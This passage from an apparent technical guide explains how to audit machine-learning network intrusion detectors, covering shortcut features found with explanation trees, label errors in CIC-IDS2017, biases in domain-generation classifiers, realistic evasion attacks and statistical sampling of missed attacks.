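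Randomly altering the first 128 bytes reduced average recall to 0.555, close to chance. Random bytes also make traffic unrealistic, which could confuse a sound model, but a detector that had learned how VPN traffic behaves should have found useful information in the remaining 656 bytes.

The second model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of simulated office traffic and attacks. One of the attacks exploits Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker get more data from a server than it should return. The tree separated these attacks from everything else by the size of the server's largest packet. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated them almost as well. The raw recording showed that the attacker had never closed the connection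 between requests, which inflated both values. The researchers then generated 1,000 attacks with the same tool, closing each connection once the server had leaked data, and the forest missed all of them.

nPrintML turns the header bits of a flow's first five packets into 4,480 features. On CIC-IDS2017, it relied on the time-to-live (TTL), a counter that the sender's operating system sets, usually to 64 or 128, and that each router on the way lowers by one. In this dataset, attacks came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so the TTL was a good clue to which machine had sent a packet. The researchers removed the TTL and other prominent features until only the optional fields of the TCP header were left, and the retrained model still reached an F1 of 0.990. So many features gave away the answer that deleting them one at a time was no remedy.

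They also tried the original nPrintML model on 12 hours of traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), labelled by Suricata, a signature-based detector. The model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows (attempts to overwhelm a server). It caught only a few port scans, because it had learned to recognise a scan by the absence of a second packet, and most scans on the campus network had a second packet. Suricata can mislabel traffic, so the average F1 of 0.282 is approximate, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain all 1,344 misses.

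Kitsune, an anomaly detector, shows why a simple baseline matters. Its developers had tested it on a recording of Mirai, malicious software that infects household devices. The tree indicated that Kitsune relied mainly on the number of packets in a period of time. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack packets out over time, the anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic. Arp and colleagues had already found that a boxplot, a simple statistical rule, did about as well as Kitsune on the same recording. These results reveal little about how Kitsune would handle other attacks if engineers trained it on better data.

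### Three rounds of new data with netUnicorn

Deleting a bad feature often leaves others that carry the same information, so some of the same researchers tried to remove the cause by collecting new data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that lets a person specify what traffic to generate and from which machines, then runs the experiment on campus computers or rented cloud servers. The researchers used it to train detectors of brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another. The training traffic came from more than 40 small computers around the UCSB campus, and the test traffic came from several commercial clouds.

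| Test F1 on cloud traffic | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

In round 1, all four models scored a perfect 1.0 on the campus data but did badly on the cloud data, mostly because of false positives. Trustee's decision tree showed that they relied almost entirely on whether the TTL was 63 or less. LIME and SHAP also ranked the TTL first in all 100 sampled decisions. Beltiukov and colleagues considered this ranking consistent with a shortcut but not enough to establish one. These local explanations showed that the TTL mattered in each case, but the rule itself came from the tree.

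The researchers still had to work out why the rule held, so they checked the campus network. Its flat layout gave nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic the same TTL. They knew that TTLs would vary more in cloud traffic, which also explained the false positives, since the models classified traffic with unfamiliar TTLs as attacks. They collected a new dataset using a more varied mix of machines for both harmless and attack traffic.

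The scores in round 2 improved only slightly, and gradient boosting didn't improve at all. The tree's top question was now about the TCP window in the server's first packet, which indicates how much data the server is ready to receive. Deciding whether this was a shortcut took more judgment, because a server under attack can become overloaded and shrink its window. The researchers reasoned that the link between window size and attacks should be weak, and the poor cloud scores supported this. They changed the attack program to open a separate connection for each password, and they added more harmless traffic from a wider range of activities.

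In round 3, the top questions were about the average size of the data segments sent to the server and the variation in packet lengths. The researchers thought these made sense, because a program that repeats login attempts sends very regular traffic. Scores on the campus data, which had been perfect because the training data was too easy, fell to between 0.88 and 0.97, while scores on the cloud data rose above 0.9.

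Simpler repairs did worse. Dropping the TTL from the first dataset gave cloud scores between 0.55 and 0.87, and dropping the window size from the second gave scores between 0.58 and 0.91. Collecting twice as much traffic in the original way, without studying the explanations, left every score below 0.6. The comparison favours using the explanations to guide collection, but it can't show which of the changes before round 3 helped most, because the researchers made several at once.

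When the researchers switched to a different password-guessing program, the new models missed more brute-force attacks, so their average F1 fell to about 0.85. Adding traffic from that program to the training data raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96. The same team scripted both the training and the test traffic, so the results are better evidence that the models transfer between the team's own environments than that they work against real intruders.

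### Wrong labels in CIC-IDS2017

Sometimes the labels in a dataset are wrong, and a model that learns them will make the same errors. CIC-IDS2017, the dataset behind the Heartbleed and nPrintML results, is among the most widely used in intrusion detection. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded it over five days with simulated users and attackers, and many researchers judged it by the high scores their models achieved on it. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the recorded packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the program that had converted the packets into flows.

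They found that CICFlowMeter ended a flow at the first packet carrying a FIN flag. In TCP, this flag means only that one side has finished sending, and the connection stays open until the other side has finished too. The last few packets of an ordinary connection therefore became a separate flow with the same label as the main one. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. Some also caused the program to swap the source and destination of a later flow, so an attack could be labeled harmless.

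The labels depended only on the addresses and the time of day. Any traffic between an attacker and a victim during an attack period counted as an attack, even if the connection failed or the attacker sent no data. For example, the controller of the simulated botnet (a group of infected machines under an attacker's command) rejected two out of three connections. Engelen and colleagues also found a flaw that relabelling could not fix. One denial-of-service tool was meant to keep connections open, but it sent requests for the server to close each one, which made the attack ineffective.

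They corrected the program, rebuilt the flows and gave connections without attack data a separate "attempted" label. They then trained a random forest on the original and corrected versions of the data, treating attempted attacks as harmless.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
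| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times, so it again did not show what happened in the rare classes. The smallest classes, such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection (both attacks on web applications), are too small to support firm conclusions. The test set had only three SQL injection flows, and the model missed all of them.

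In the original data, recall for botnet traffic was only 0.45, and the model had learned to recognise this traffic by reset packets, which appear when a machine rejects a connection. Once the researchers reclassified the failed connections, the absence of reset packets became an important sign of botnet traffic. That probably reflects the new labelling rule as much as how botnets behave. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that examines one flow at a time can't determine whether a failed connection belongs to an attack. A security team might still want an alert for a failed botnet connection, because a machine that fails to reach its controller is still infected.

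After a first round of corrections, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many more errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, including in how the attacks were carried out, in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. They rebuilt the data and published their labelling rules, which other researchers could check for the first time. Another re-examination, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found packets out of order, duplicate packets and attacks that weren't labelled as attacks.

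Standard network equipment closes the record of a long connection after a set time and starts a new one. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that CICFlowMeter lacks this timeout in both its original and patched versions. A long download may therefore appear as one flow in the training data and as several on a live network, with different durations and packet counts.

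*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists at least three repaired versions of the two datasets, so a reviewer needs to know which one was used for a reported score. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts with a corrected release and removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This leaves 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with about 159,000 in the version that Engelen and colleagues corrected. If copies of a flow are in both the training and test data, a model can score well by memorizing them.

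### Pre-trained traffic models

Engineers often train newer models in two stages. They first use large amounts of unlabelled traffic to teach a model general patterns, then a smaller labelled set to teach it a particular task. They hope the first stage makes the model rely less on incidental patterns in the labelled data.

*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, reports on nine models they examined from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023. All nine had F1 scores close to 1. Two of them, ET-BERT and YaTC, are pre-trained models that classify network traffic, some of it encrypted. The researchers concluded that none of the nine could be trusted outside the setting in which it was trained, and traced every failure to how people had collected, generated, represented or used the data.

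The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it appears. Seven of the models are those Jacobs and colleagues examined in 2022, when they described three of the seven faults only as likely or potential. The editorial is not peer-reviewed, most of its writers helped to create Trustee, and they chose the papers through an informal search. They had to leave out any model whose results they couldn't reproduce. The sample can't show how common such faults are, though it includes some heavily cited work.

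Trustee is also more limited with these models. Willinger and colleagues say they have used it mainly on supervised models, and they don't claim that it works directly on models that learn without labels. A reviewer can use it to examine the finished classifier, but the explanation may not show what the model learned in the first stage, or whether the same fault would return when engineers adapt the model to another task.

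### When the explanation is wrong

A reviewer who finds one shortcut has shown that the model has a fault, but finding none does little to show that the model is sound. Jacobs and colleagues say this explicitly about Trustee, and Beltiukov and colleagues give the same warning about their round 3 models. The tree may have omitted the relevant branch, the reviewer may not have recognised it, or the shortcut may involve something that is constant throughout the available data. For example, recordings from a single office can't show how the model will behave in another office.

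An explanation can also have excellent fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the model's outputs, and still misrepresent how the model reaches them. The clearest example is the VPN detector, whose tree matched the model perfectly on the test cases and implied that changing three bytes would make it misclassify every VPN session. When the researchers changed those bytes, the F1 score stayed at 0.955. The model had other shortcuts it could use, and its performance fell only after they altered much longer stretches of the data.

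The Heartbleed tree was incomplete in a similar way. Its first split was on the size of the server's largest packet, and the 1,000 new attacks had packets about as large as the old ones. According to the tree, the forest should have caught them all. In both cases, the tree described the model well on the data used to build the tree but predicted the model's behavior poorly once the traffic changed. Reviewers should therefore also measure fidelity on altered or new traffic, and test a suspected shortcut before reporting it.

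Explanations of the same model may differ because several features often carry the same information. If the TTL and the window size both separate attacks from harmless traffic, one tree may split on the TTL and another on the window size, although the model uses both. LIME and SHAP can likewise assign different importance to each feature. Agreement between methods isn't conclusive, since they can all miss a feature that matters only in rare cases. When Beltiukov and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and Trustee identified the same features, the shortcuts were so dominant that almost any method would have found them.

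When Trustee prunes a tree, it ranks branches by how many flows they classify, so a shortcut that affects a small group of users or an uncommon attack may not appear. For example, the version of CIC-IDS2017 that Engelen and colleagues examined contains only 11 Heartbleed flows. Heartbleed reached the top of Trustee's tree because the researchers using Trustee had first copied examples of the rarer classes until all classes were the same size. A reviewer concerned about a small group should also copy examples from that group, or ask for more branches.

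All these checks depend on someone who knows the network. An expert in machine learning could see that a model used byte 49 or a TTL of 63, but only someone who understood packet headers and the layout of the campus could explain why that was a mistake. Network experts can also be wrong, either by accepting a familiar feature too readily or by dismissing an unfamiliar one that does indicate an attack. Willinger and colleagues suggest that experts may occasionally learn something new from a strange-looking rule.

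Beltiukov and colleagues recommend having several experts check each other's conclusions, which adds to work that is already largely manual. There is also little evidence on how well outsiders would read the trees. In these studies, most of the people reading them had helped build the tool, and Jacobs and colleagues left testing Trustee with network operators and security staff to future research.

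## Testing whether a weakness can be exploited

An explanation can suggest a weakness that does not exist, as happened with the three bytes in the VPN detector. To find out whether a weakness matters, the reviewer has to change the traffic itself and see whether the model still detects the attack.

### From a suspicion to a test

Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model detects password guessing by the short pauses between attempts. The reviewer can test this on an isolated network in four steps.

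1. State the suspicion as a prediction that could fail. For example, the model will miss at least 10% of the attacks it now catches if the pauses are three times as long.
2. Run the attacks again with longer pauses and everything else unchanged, and confirm that they still work. Here, the program must still reach the login page and get an answer to each password.
3. Put the old and new traffic through the model at its normal threshold, and count the attacks that it caught before but misses now.
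4. Repeat the test on another network.

Step 2 is usually the hardest, because changing one property tends to change others. Longer pauses make each flow last longer, and if a pause exceeds the flow recorder's timeout, one conversation becomes several records. The reviewer should therefore compare all the features before and after the change. It also helps to make a second change that shouldn't matter, such as trying the same passwords in a different order.

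If the model originally caught 200 attacks and misses 30 of them when the pauses are longer, it has lost 15% of its detections, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. If it misses only two when the order changes, the pauses are the likely cause. But the result may depend on the test network. Slow guessing may stand out on a quiet network, but on a busy one it may be hard to tell from people mistyping their passwords.

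### A domain-name classifier with 99.86% accuracy

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) ran this kind of test on classifiers used to detect infected machines. Malware has to contact its controller, but defenders could easily block a fixed address. Many kinds of malware therefore contain a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of domain names from a starting value. The attacker, who knows the starting value, needs to register only one of the names, while defenders have to block them all. The infected machine looks up one name after another, and most of the lookups fail because nobody has registered the name.

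The classifiers are meant to pick out these names from all the failed lookups on a network, using only the name itself and not which machine looked it up or how often. Drichel and Meyer took malicious names from DGArchive, a collection of about 123 million names from 106 algorithms. The harmless names came from a month of failed lookups at RWTH Aachen University in 2017. The researchers retrained the best published classifier, a neural network, on equal numbers of each and reproduced its reported performance. It classified 99.86% of names correctly, catching 99.98% of the malicious ones and flagging about 0.26% of the harmless ones.

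They then compared 20 explanation methods, which score how much each character in a name contributed to the classifier's answer. If a method works, removing the characters it ranks highest should change that answer. The researchers also checked whether each method singled out a few characters, gave similar explanations for classifiers trained on different parts of the data, and ran quickly. They kept the five best methods, used software to group names with similar explanations, and reviewed the groups by hand.

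The classifier had five biases. It tended to accept names that were long, had many dots, began with a certain prefix or had an ending it hadn't seen in training. The fifth bias came from the harmless data. About 7.6% of the harmless training names were invalid, while every malicious name was valid. Other harmless names contained the university's own domain. Such names are easy to recognise, so they made the false-positive rate look lower than it was.

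The researchers tested several of these suspicions separately. To test length, they modified an algorithm that always generates 12 characters before the ending so that it produced domain names of every permitted length, about 147,000 in all. The share of names that a related classifier, which also identifies the algorithm, accepted as harmless rose sharply whenever the extra length required another dot, sometimes to more than half. It fell again as names grew longer without another dot. Length and the number of dots were correlated in the training data, and this pattern suggests that the dots caused much of the effect.

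To test the endings, the researchers retrained the classifier without any names from Mirai, which uses three endings. The classifier then caught every Mirai name with two of the endings and missed every name with the third, although the same algorithm had generated them all. One of the two endings it caught was also missing from the new training data, but the explanations showed that its last two letters matched those of another ending that was common among malicious names. The researchers called this lucky for the defenders.

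In the simplest and most effective test, the researchers took the 585,907 malicious names that the classifiers had caught and made one trivial change to a part of each name that an attacker can choose freely. The classifiers then missed 434,916 of them (74%). The property responsible appeared in only about 3,600 of roughly 1.2 million training names, so a reviewer who looked only at common properties would have overlooked it. Exploiting the biases also worked against two classifiers with different designs, which suggests that the training data caused the biases.

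### The cost of removing the biases

Drichel and Meyer next measured how well the classifier performed without these clues. They removed invalid names, used each registered domain only once, and then withheld parts of the name that an attacker can easily change.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy | Malicious names caught | Harmless names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full names, original data | 99.86% | 99.98% | 0.26% |
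| Full names, valid and varied data | 96.92% | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| The same, without endings | 95.42% | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| The same, without subdomains | 93.08% | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Only the registered part | 89.14% | 88.82% | 10.54% |

The drop between the first two rows occurred because the researchers made the test harder by removing the easy cases and the repetition. The classifier still saw full names, so it hadn't lost any information. The remaining drop is a closer measure of how much performance is lost by ignoring clues that an attacker can manipulate. With only the registered part of the name, the classifier missed every name from two of the algorithms. It probably also kept some of its preference for long names.

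The researchers then tried this last version on another network. They trained it on the university's names from October and November 2017 and on malicious names known by the end of that period. They tested it on about 311 million harmless failed lookups from April 2019, which came from the company Siemens's networks in Asia, Europe and the United States, and on names that 46 algorithms had generated in the same month. The classifier caught an average of 85.7% of each algorithm's names and flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones.

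That false-positive rate is far below the 10.5% in the table, probably because the earlier test used each registered domain only once, whereas company machines look up many variations of the same domains. The classifier also performed well despite the 17-month gap. Four of the 46 algorithms were unknown when the researchers trained it. It detected every name from three of them, but only 15% of the names from the fourth.

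Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% is too high for acting on single names, because it would flag nearly 1.6 million harmless names in a month. The 46 algorithms generated only about 1.2 million names in that time, so even if infected machines had looked up all of them and the classifier had caught every one, fewer than half of the flagged names would have been malicious. A stricter threshold would lower the false-positive rate to 0.1–0.2%, but the classifier would catch only about 67–78% of malicious names. Drichel and Meyer point out that nobody should judge a machine by one lookup. An infected machine usually tries many names, so a classifier that misses some of them can still detect the machine.

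The proposed replacement therefore adds information about the network. It discards invalid names and runs two classifiers, one on the full name and one on the registered part alone. If only the registered-part classifier flags a name, somebody may be exploiting a bias. If only the full-name classifier flags it, the name may come from an algorithm that the other can't recognise. A display shows analysts which machines looked up each name, how often, and which characters influenced the result.

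The researchers claim that this system keeps the detection rate of the best classifiers, but they measured the classifiers only separately. They illustrated the display with mock data and left its evaluation to future work. The system's performance depends heavily on how it handles disagreement between the classifiers. If both must flag a name before the system raises an alert, the trivial change will still defeat it, but if either is enough, it will raise more false alerts.

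### What the attacker controls

The trivial change required no access to the classifier or its training data. Other attacks require much more, so it helps to sort them by what the attacker must control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For models that classify or score data, it sorts attacks by the stage of the attack, the attacker's goal, the capabilities required and the attacker's knowledge of the system.

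| What the attacker controls | Attack | Possible effect on a network-security model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs at run time | Evasion | Attack traffic passes as harmless |
| Training data | Poisoning | The model learns to make errors |
| Repeated queries | Model extraction, black-box evasion | The attacker learns how the model decides, or finds inputs that it misses |

An attacker who poisons a model may try to make the whole model unreliable or to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond wrongly to a particular pattern, which the attacker later adds to real traffic. This requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. Analysts' labels can also carry false information into the training data.

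Attackers can also use repeated queries to learn about the training data, such as whether it contained a particular record. The taxonomy includes attackers who control the model or its source code, perhaps through a supplier. It treats language models separately because they are open to other attacks, such as instructions hidden in the logs they read.

Attackers differ in what they know about a model as well as in what they can control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces available to ordinary users. A cloud service that returns a score for every input has such an interface, but an intrusion detection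 system sends its alerts to security staff, so an attacker may not see them. A bot detector on a public website reveals more, since visitors can see whether it challenged them.

### Attacks that no packet could carry

Many published attacks assume white-box access. One of the simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, give as

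*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*)

Here *x* is the list of feature values for a flow, and *J* measures the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows whether raising each value would increase or reduce the error. The attack moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internal settings.

The resulting numbers may describe a flow that can't exist. Suppose a flow has ten packets totaling 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes each. If the attack raises the average to 520 and lowers the total to 4,900, no set of ten packets matches both numbers. The attack might also change a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the flow uses TCP, from 0 to 0.1, a value no real flow can have. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) distinguishes these feature-space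 attacks, which alter the model's inputs directly, from problem-space attacks, which alter the actual traffic. Only a problem-space attack shows that somebody could send the traffic.

A realistic attacker also lacks much of the necessary information, according to Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2021). They considered an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to remain undetected, and assessed five things the attacker might try to obtain.

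- **The model.** It usually runs on one of the best-protected machines in the network. Anyone who could take over that machine would have easier ways to avoid detection.
- **The training data.** The organisation or its vendor normally keeps this elsewhere. If the system learns from live traffic, the attacker can generate some, but can't be sure that it will enter the training data.
- **The features.** An expert can guess some of them, because most detectors use similar measurements, such as duration and packet size.
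- **Feedback.** The attacker doesn't see the alerts, and every query adds suspicious traffic. If the system blocks traffic automatically, however, the attacker can see which connections fail. A determined attacker might also buy the same product and experiment on it.
- **Control over the inputs.** The attacker can change the traffic, but can't change feature values directly without taking over the software that calculates them.

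Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker has no feedback and no access to the training data, and changes real traffic after guessing some of the features. Few of the attacks they surveyed fit this description. For example, one poisoning attack reduced accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but it required an attacker who could read and add to the training data and who knew every feature.

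Researchers still test against unrealistic attackers, sometimes deliberately. elShehaby and Matrawy call white-box access to a working intrusion detector highly unrealistic, yet they tested about 2,200 model configurations against attackers who had it. Attacks succeeded more often against models with more layers and, beyond 30 features, against those with more features. They recommend small models, although with only 12 features the F1 score on unaltered traffic was between 0.960 and 0.978, compared with at least 0.995 with 30 or more.

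They argue that a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge is even more useful against a weaker one. This holds only if the weaker attacker makes the same kind of change. Their attacks make small, carefully calculated changes and limit how far each value can move, so a model that resists them may still fail when someone pads packets or slows down traffic, which can change a few values by a large amount.

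### Simple changes that work

Crude changes to attack traffic have reduced detection in experiments. In a 2019 study that Apruzzese and colleagues consider realistic, Aiken and Scott-Hayward modified the contents of attack packets, knowing only some of the detector's features. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. However, they had trained the detector on CIC-IDS2017, so the fall may partly reflect the faults in that dataset.

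In another experiment described in the same survey, Wu and colleagues used a program that learned by trial and error to add redundant data to botnet traffic. The altered traffic evaded detection in almost 80% of cases after only dozens of queries, but the program needed to see the detector's output. Attackers could see the output of Google Chrome's phishing detector because it ran inside the browser, where anyone could test pages on it without limit. Researchers worked out how it scored pages and disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. The same model would have been harder to study if it had run on a company's own server.

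There is less evidence from real attackers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient calculations. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim may never notice an attack that evades detection. The researchers also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 and left them for experts to triage. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades.

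These were web pages rather than network traffic, and the sample excluded any pages the detector had confidently accepted. The researchers admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title, but their findings are consistent with the experiments on network traffic. A reviewer with limited time should start with changes that an attacker could make easily and without seeing the model, before testing gradient attacks.

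It is hard to judge how much money and effort an attack takes. Researchers often measure this by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined 88 papers on attacks and defences of this kind, published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

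Assumptions about how much effort an attack takes can also become outdated. The 2021 assessment of realistic attackers assumed that only skilled and highly motivated people would buy a detector and recreate the target's network to study it. It also noted that sending queries slowly enough to avoid notice could take days or weeks. AI agents that can do some of this work would let more people carry out such attacks. Reviewers who skip a test because the attack seems to require too much effort should record that reason and check it again as AI tools improve. An agent would still be unable to learn from alerts it never sees.

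### After a model passes

Suppose the model catches all 200 attacks that a reviewer has modified. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate for such attacks could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. That limit applies to attacks drawn at random from the same kind, but an attacker who finds one that the model misses can keep using it.

Passing a test also tells the reviewer only about the property that was changed. A model that still detects password guessing when the pauses are longer may miss it when the packets are larger as well. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten properties with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. The reviewer has to choose combinations that an attacker could easily produce and that explanations or past incidents make plausible.

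Changing inputs at run time is also a poor way to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the pattern the attacker chose. To look for poisoning, the reviewer has to find out where the training data came from and who could have altered it.

Testing the model alone may also give a different result from testing the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam filter at Facebook in which several layers combine machine learning with other methods, so an attacker who fools one model may still fail. A model can also detect an attack in the laboratory but miss it in use because the flow recorder dropped half the attack's packets. The reviewer should therefore send some of the modified attacks through the complete system and check that an alert reaches an analyst.

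Finally, attackers may change their methods after the test. In the Siemens trial, the classifier mostly missed the new algorithm, and testing the classifier on only the 42 older ones would not have revealed this weakness.

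## Choosing which traffic people review

A laboratory test covers only the attacks somebody thought to include. On a live network, analysts triaging alerts see only what the model flagged, so people have to review traffic it passed as harmless to find out what it misses. Otherwise, a SOC can close thousands of alerts a month without learning whether its model catches most attacks or very few.

### What a random audit can show

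In a random audit, people judge events drawn at random from those the model passed. Suppose a share *p* of the passed events are really attacks. The chance that *n* randomly chosen events include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest share that still fits a clean sample at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers find no attacks among 3,000 passed events, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up at most about 0.1% (3/3,000) of everything the model passed. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) That still allows up to 1,000 missed attacks per million passed events. At three minutes an event, the audit takes 150 hours.

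The result is even weaker on the network from the base-rate example, where the model catches 99 of the 100 attacks among 10 million flows a day. A clean sample of 3,000 flows that the model passed can't rule out 10,000 missed attacks, so the audit alone is compatible with a recall of 1%. The model actually misses one attack a day, and the sample has about a 0.03% chance of including it. To confirm such a low miss rate, reviewers would have to check about 30 million flows, or three days' traffic, and find them all clean.

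Small audits are much better at catching large failures. If a faulty update makes the model pass enough attacks to make up 1% of passed events, a sample of 300 of those events has a 95% chance of including at least one attack.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only a share *s*, the bound rises to about 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). Research on how a model's verdict affects the people checking it suggests two values to try, 0.83 and 0.54. With 3,000 clean events, the bound becomes 0.12% if *s* is 0.83 and 0.19% if it is 0.54, or about 1,200 and 1,850 missed attacks per million. Getting back to 0.1% would take about 3,600 clean events at 0.83 and 5,600 at 0.54. The formula also treats *s* as the same for every attack, but a larger sample won't help reviewers find a kind of attack they never recognise.

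Sampling machines can be more efficient than sampling flows. Suppose one infected machine among 5,000 sends 200 of the day's 10 million flows. A random sample of 3,000 flows has about a 6% chance of including at least one of those 200. A random sample of 300 machines, with a summary of each one's traffic for the day, also has a 6% chance of including the infected machine. Each summary takes longer to read than a flow, but it shows patterns that no single flow could, such as a connection to the same server every ten minutes.

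### Sampling some events more than others

Most passed events are so plainly harmless that reviewers learn little from them, so a team can give some events a higher chance of selection. Events that scored just below the alert threshold are an obvious choice, because a slightly different model would have flagged them. So are events unlike anything in the training data, because the model had no similar examples to learn from. A team may also favour traffic to its most valuable machines, such as the server that holds everyone's passwords, because missing an attack there does more harm, even if attacks there are no more common.

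The raw results of such an audit are misleading because the reviewers looked where they expected to find attacks. To correct for this, they have to count each attack they find as 1 divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of events it represents.

Take a model that passes a million events, 10,000 of which scored close to the threshold. Reviewers check 1,000 of those 10,000 and 1,000 of the remaining 990,000. They find 20 attacks in the first group and one in the second. Without weights, 21 attacks in 2,000 events would suggest about 10,500 missed attacks per million. But each event in the first group had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and each event in the second a 1 in 990 chance, so the estimate should be

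20 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,190

This estimate is unbiased if reviewers recognise every attack, meaning that the results of many repeated audits would average out to the true number. A single result can still be far off. Here one low-scoring attack accounts for 990 of the 1,190. The estimate would have been 200 if the sample had missed that attack, and 2,180 if it had included one more like it. The audit has found a useful group of borderline misses, but with a standard error of about 990, its estimate of the total is very imprecise.

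The method works only if the team records each event's chance of selection at the time of sampling, and if every event has some chance of being selected. A team that never samples traffic between its own offices can't use weights to estimate what the model misses there.

### Planted attacks, second detectors and threat hunting

Since real missed attacks are hard to find, a team can plant test attacks. Staff run known attacks on the live network at random times, keep a private log of them and check how far each one gets through the detection process. Suppose they plant 200. The flow recorder captures 196, the model flags 170 of those, and analysts escalate 150 to an investigation. The whole system has caught 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 80%. It lost 4 attacks at the recorder, 26 at the model and 20 at the analysts' review.

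The team can also estimate *s* by planting attacks in an audit sample. If reviewers recognise 83 of 100 planted attacks, *s* is about 0.83, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.89. The estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones. It will be too high if analysts learn to spot the tests, perhaps because they always come from the same machine. Staff have to remove the planted traffic before engineers retrain the model, or the model may learn to recognise the tests.

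Comparing two detectors can reveal attacks that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers examine the events that one detector flags and the other passes, as in the proposal to run two domain-name classifiers side by side. The overlap between the detectors also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 attacks flagged by detector A and 60 flagged by detector B, with 48 attacks flagged by both. A caught 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If A caught 80% of all attacks, there were 100 in total. Together the detectors found 92, so both missed eight.

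That estimate depends on the detectors making independent errors. If engineers trained both on the same data, the detectors will probably miss the same attacks, and the real number will be higher than eight. Disagreement can also waste reviewers' time. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that combines five models and sets aside verdicts that look unreliable. In every test period, it rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. The researchers suspected that DroidEvolver compared new apps with too small a store of old ones.

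In threat hunting, an analyst starts from a suspicion, for example that an intruder is using stolen passwords at night, and searches the records for evidence. This can reveal a new kind of attack that both detectors miss and that nobody knew how to plant. However, the hunter doesn't sample events with known probabilities, so the results can't be used to estimate how many attacks the model misses. A hunt may also find nothing only because the suspicion was wrong.

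### A measure of how unusual a case is

To sample unusual events more often, a team needs a way to measure how unusual each event is. Researchers who study drift have developed several such measures. A team can use them to pick individual cases for people to judge, or as a warning that the whole model needs review. Much of the evidence for these measures comes from malware files, which are easier to collect and label than network traffic.

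One such measure is the conformal p-value, the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new case. Calculating it requires a score for unusualness. If the model is a random forest of 100 decision trees, the score can be the number of trees that vote against the forest's verdict. Suppose the forest passes a flow as harmless, but 30 trees disagree. The reviewer looks at 1,000 known harmless flows and finds 12 for which at least 30 trees disagreed:

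p-value = 12 ÷ 1,000 = 0.012

So only 1.2% of harmless flows look this odd to the forest, and a person should probably check the verdict.

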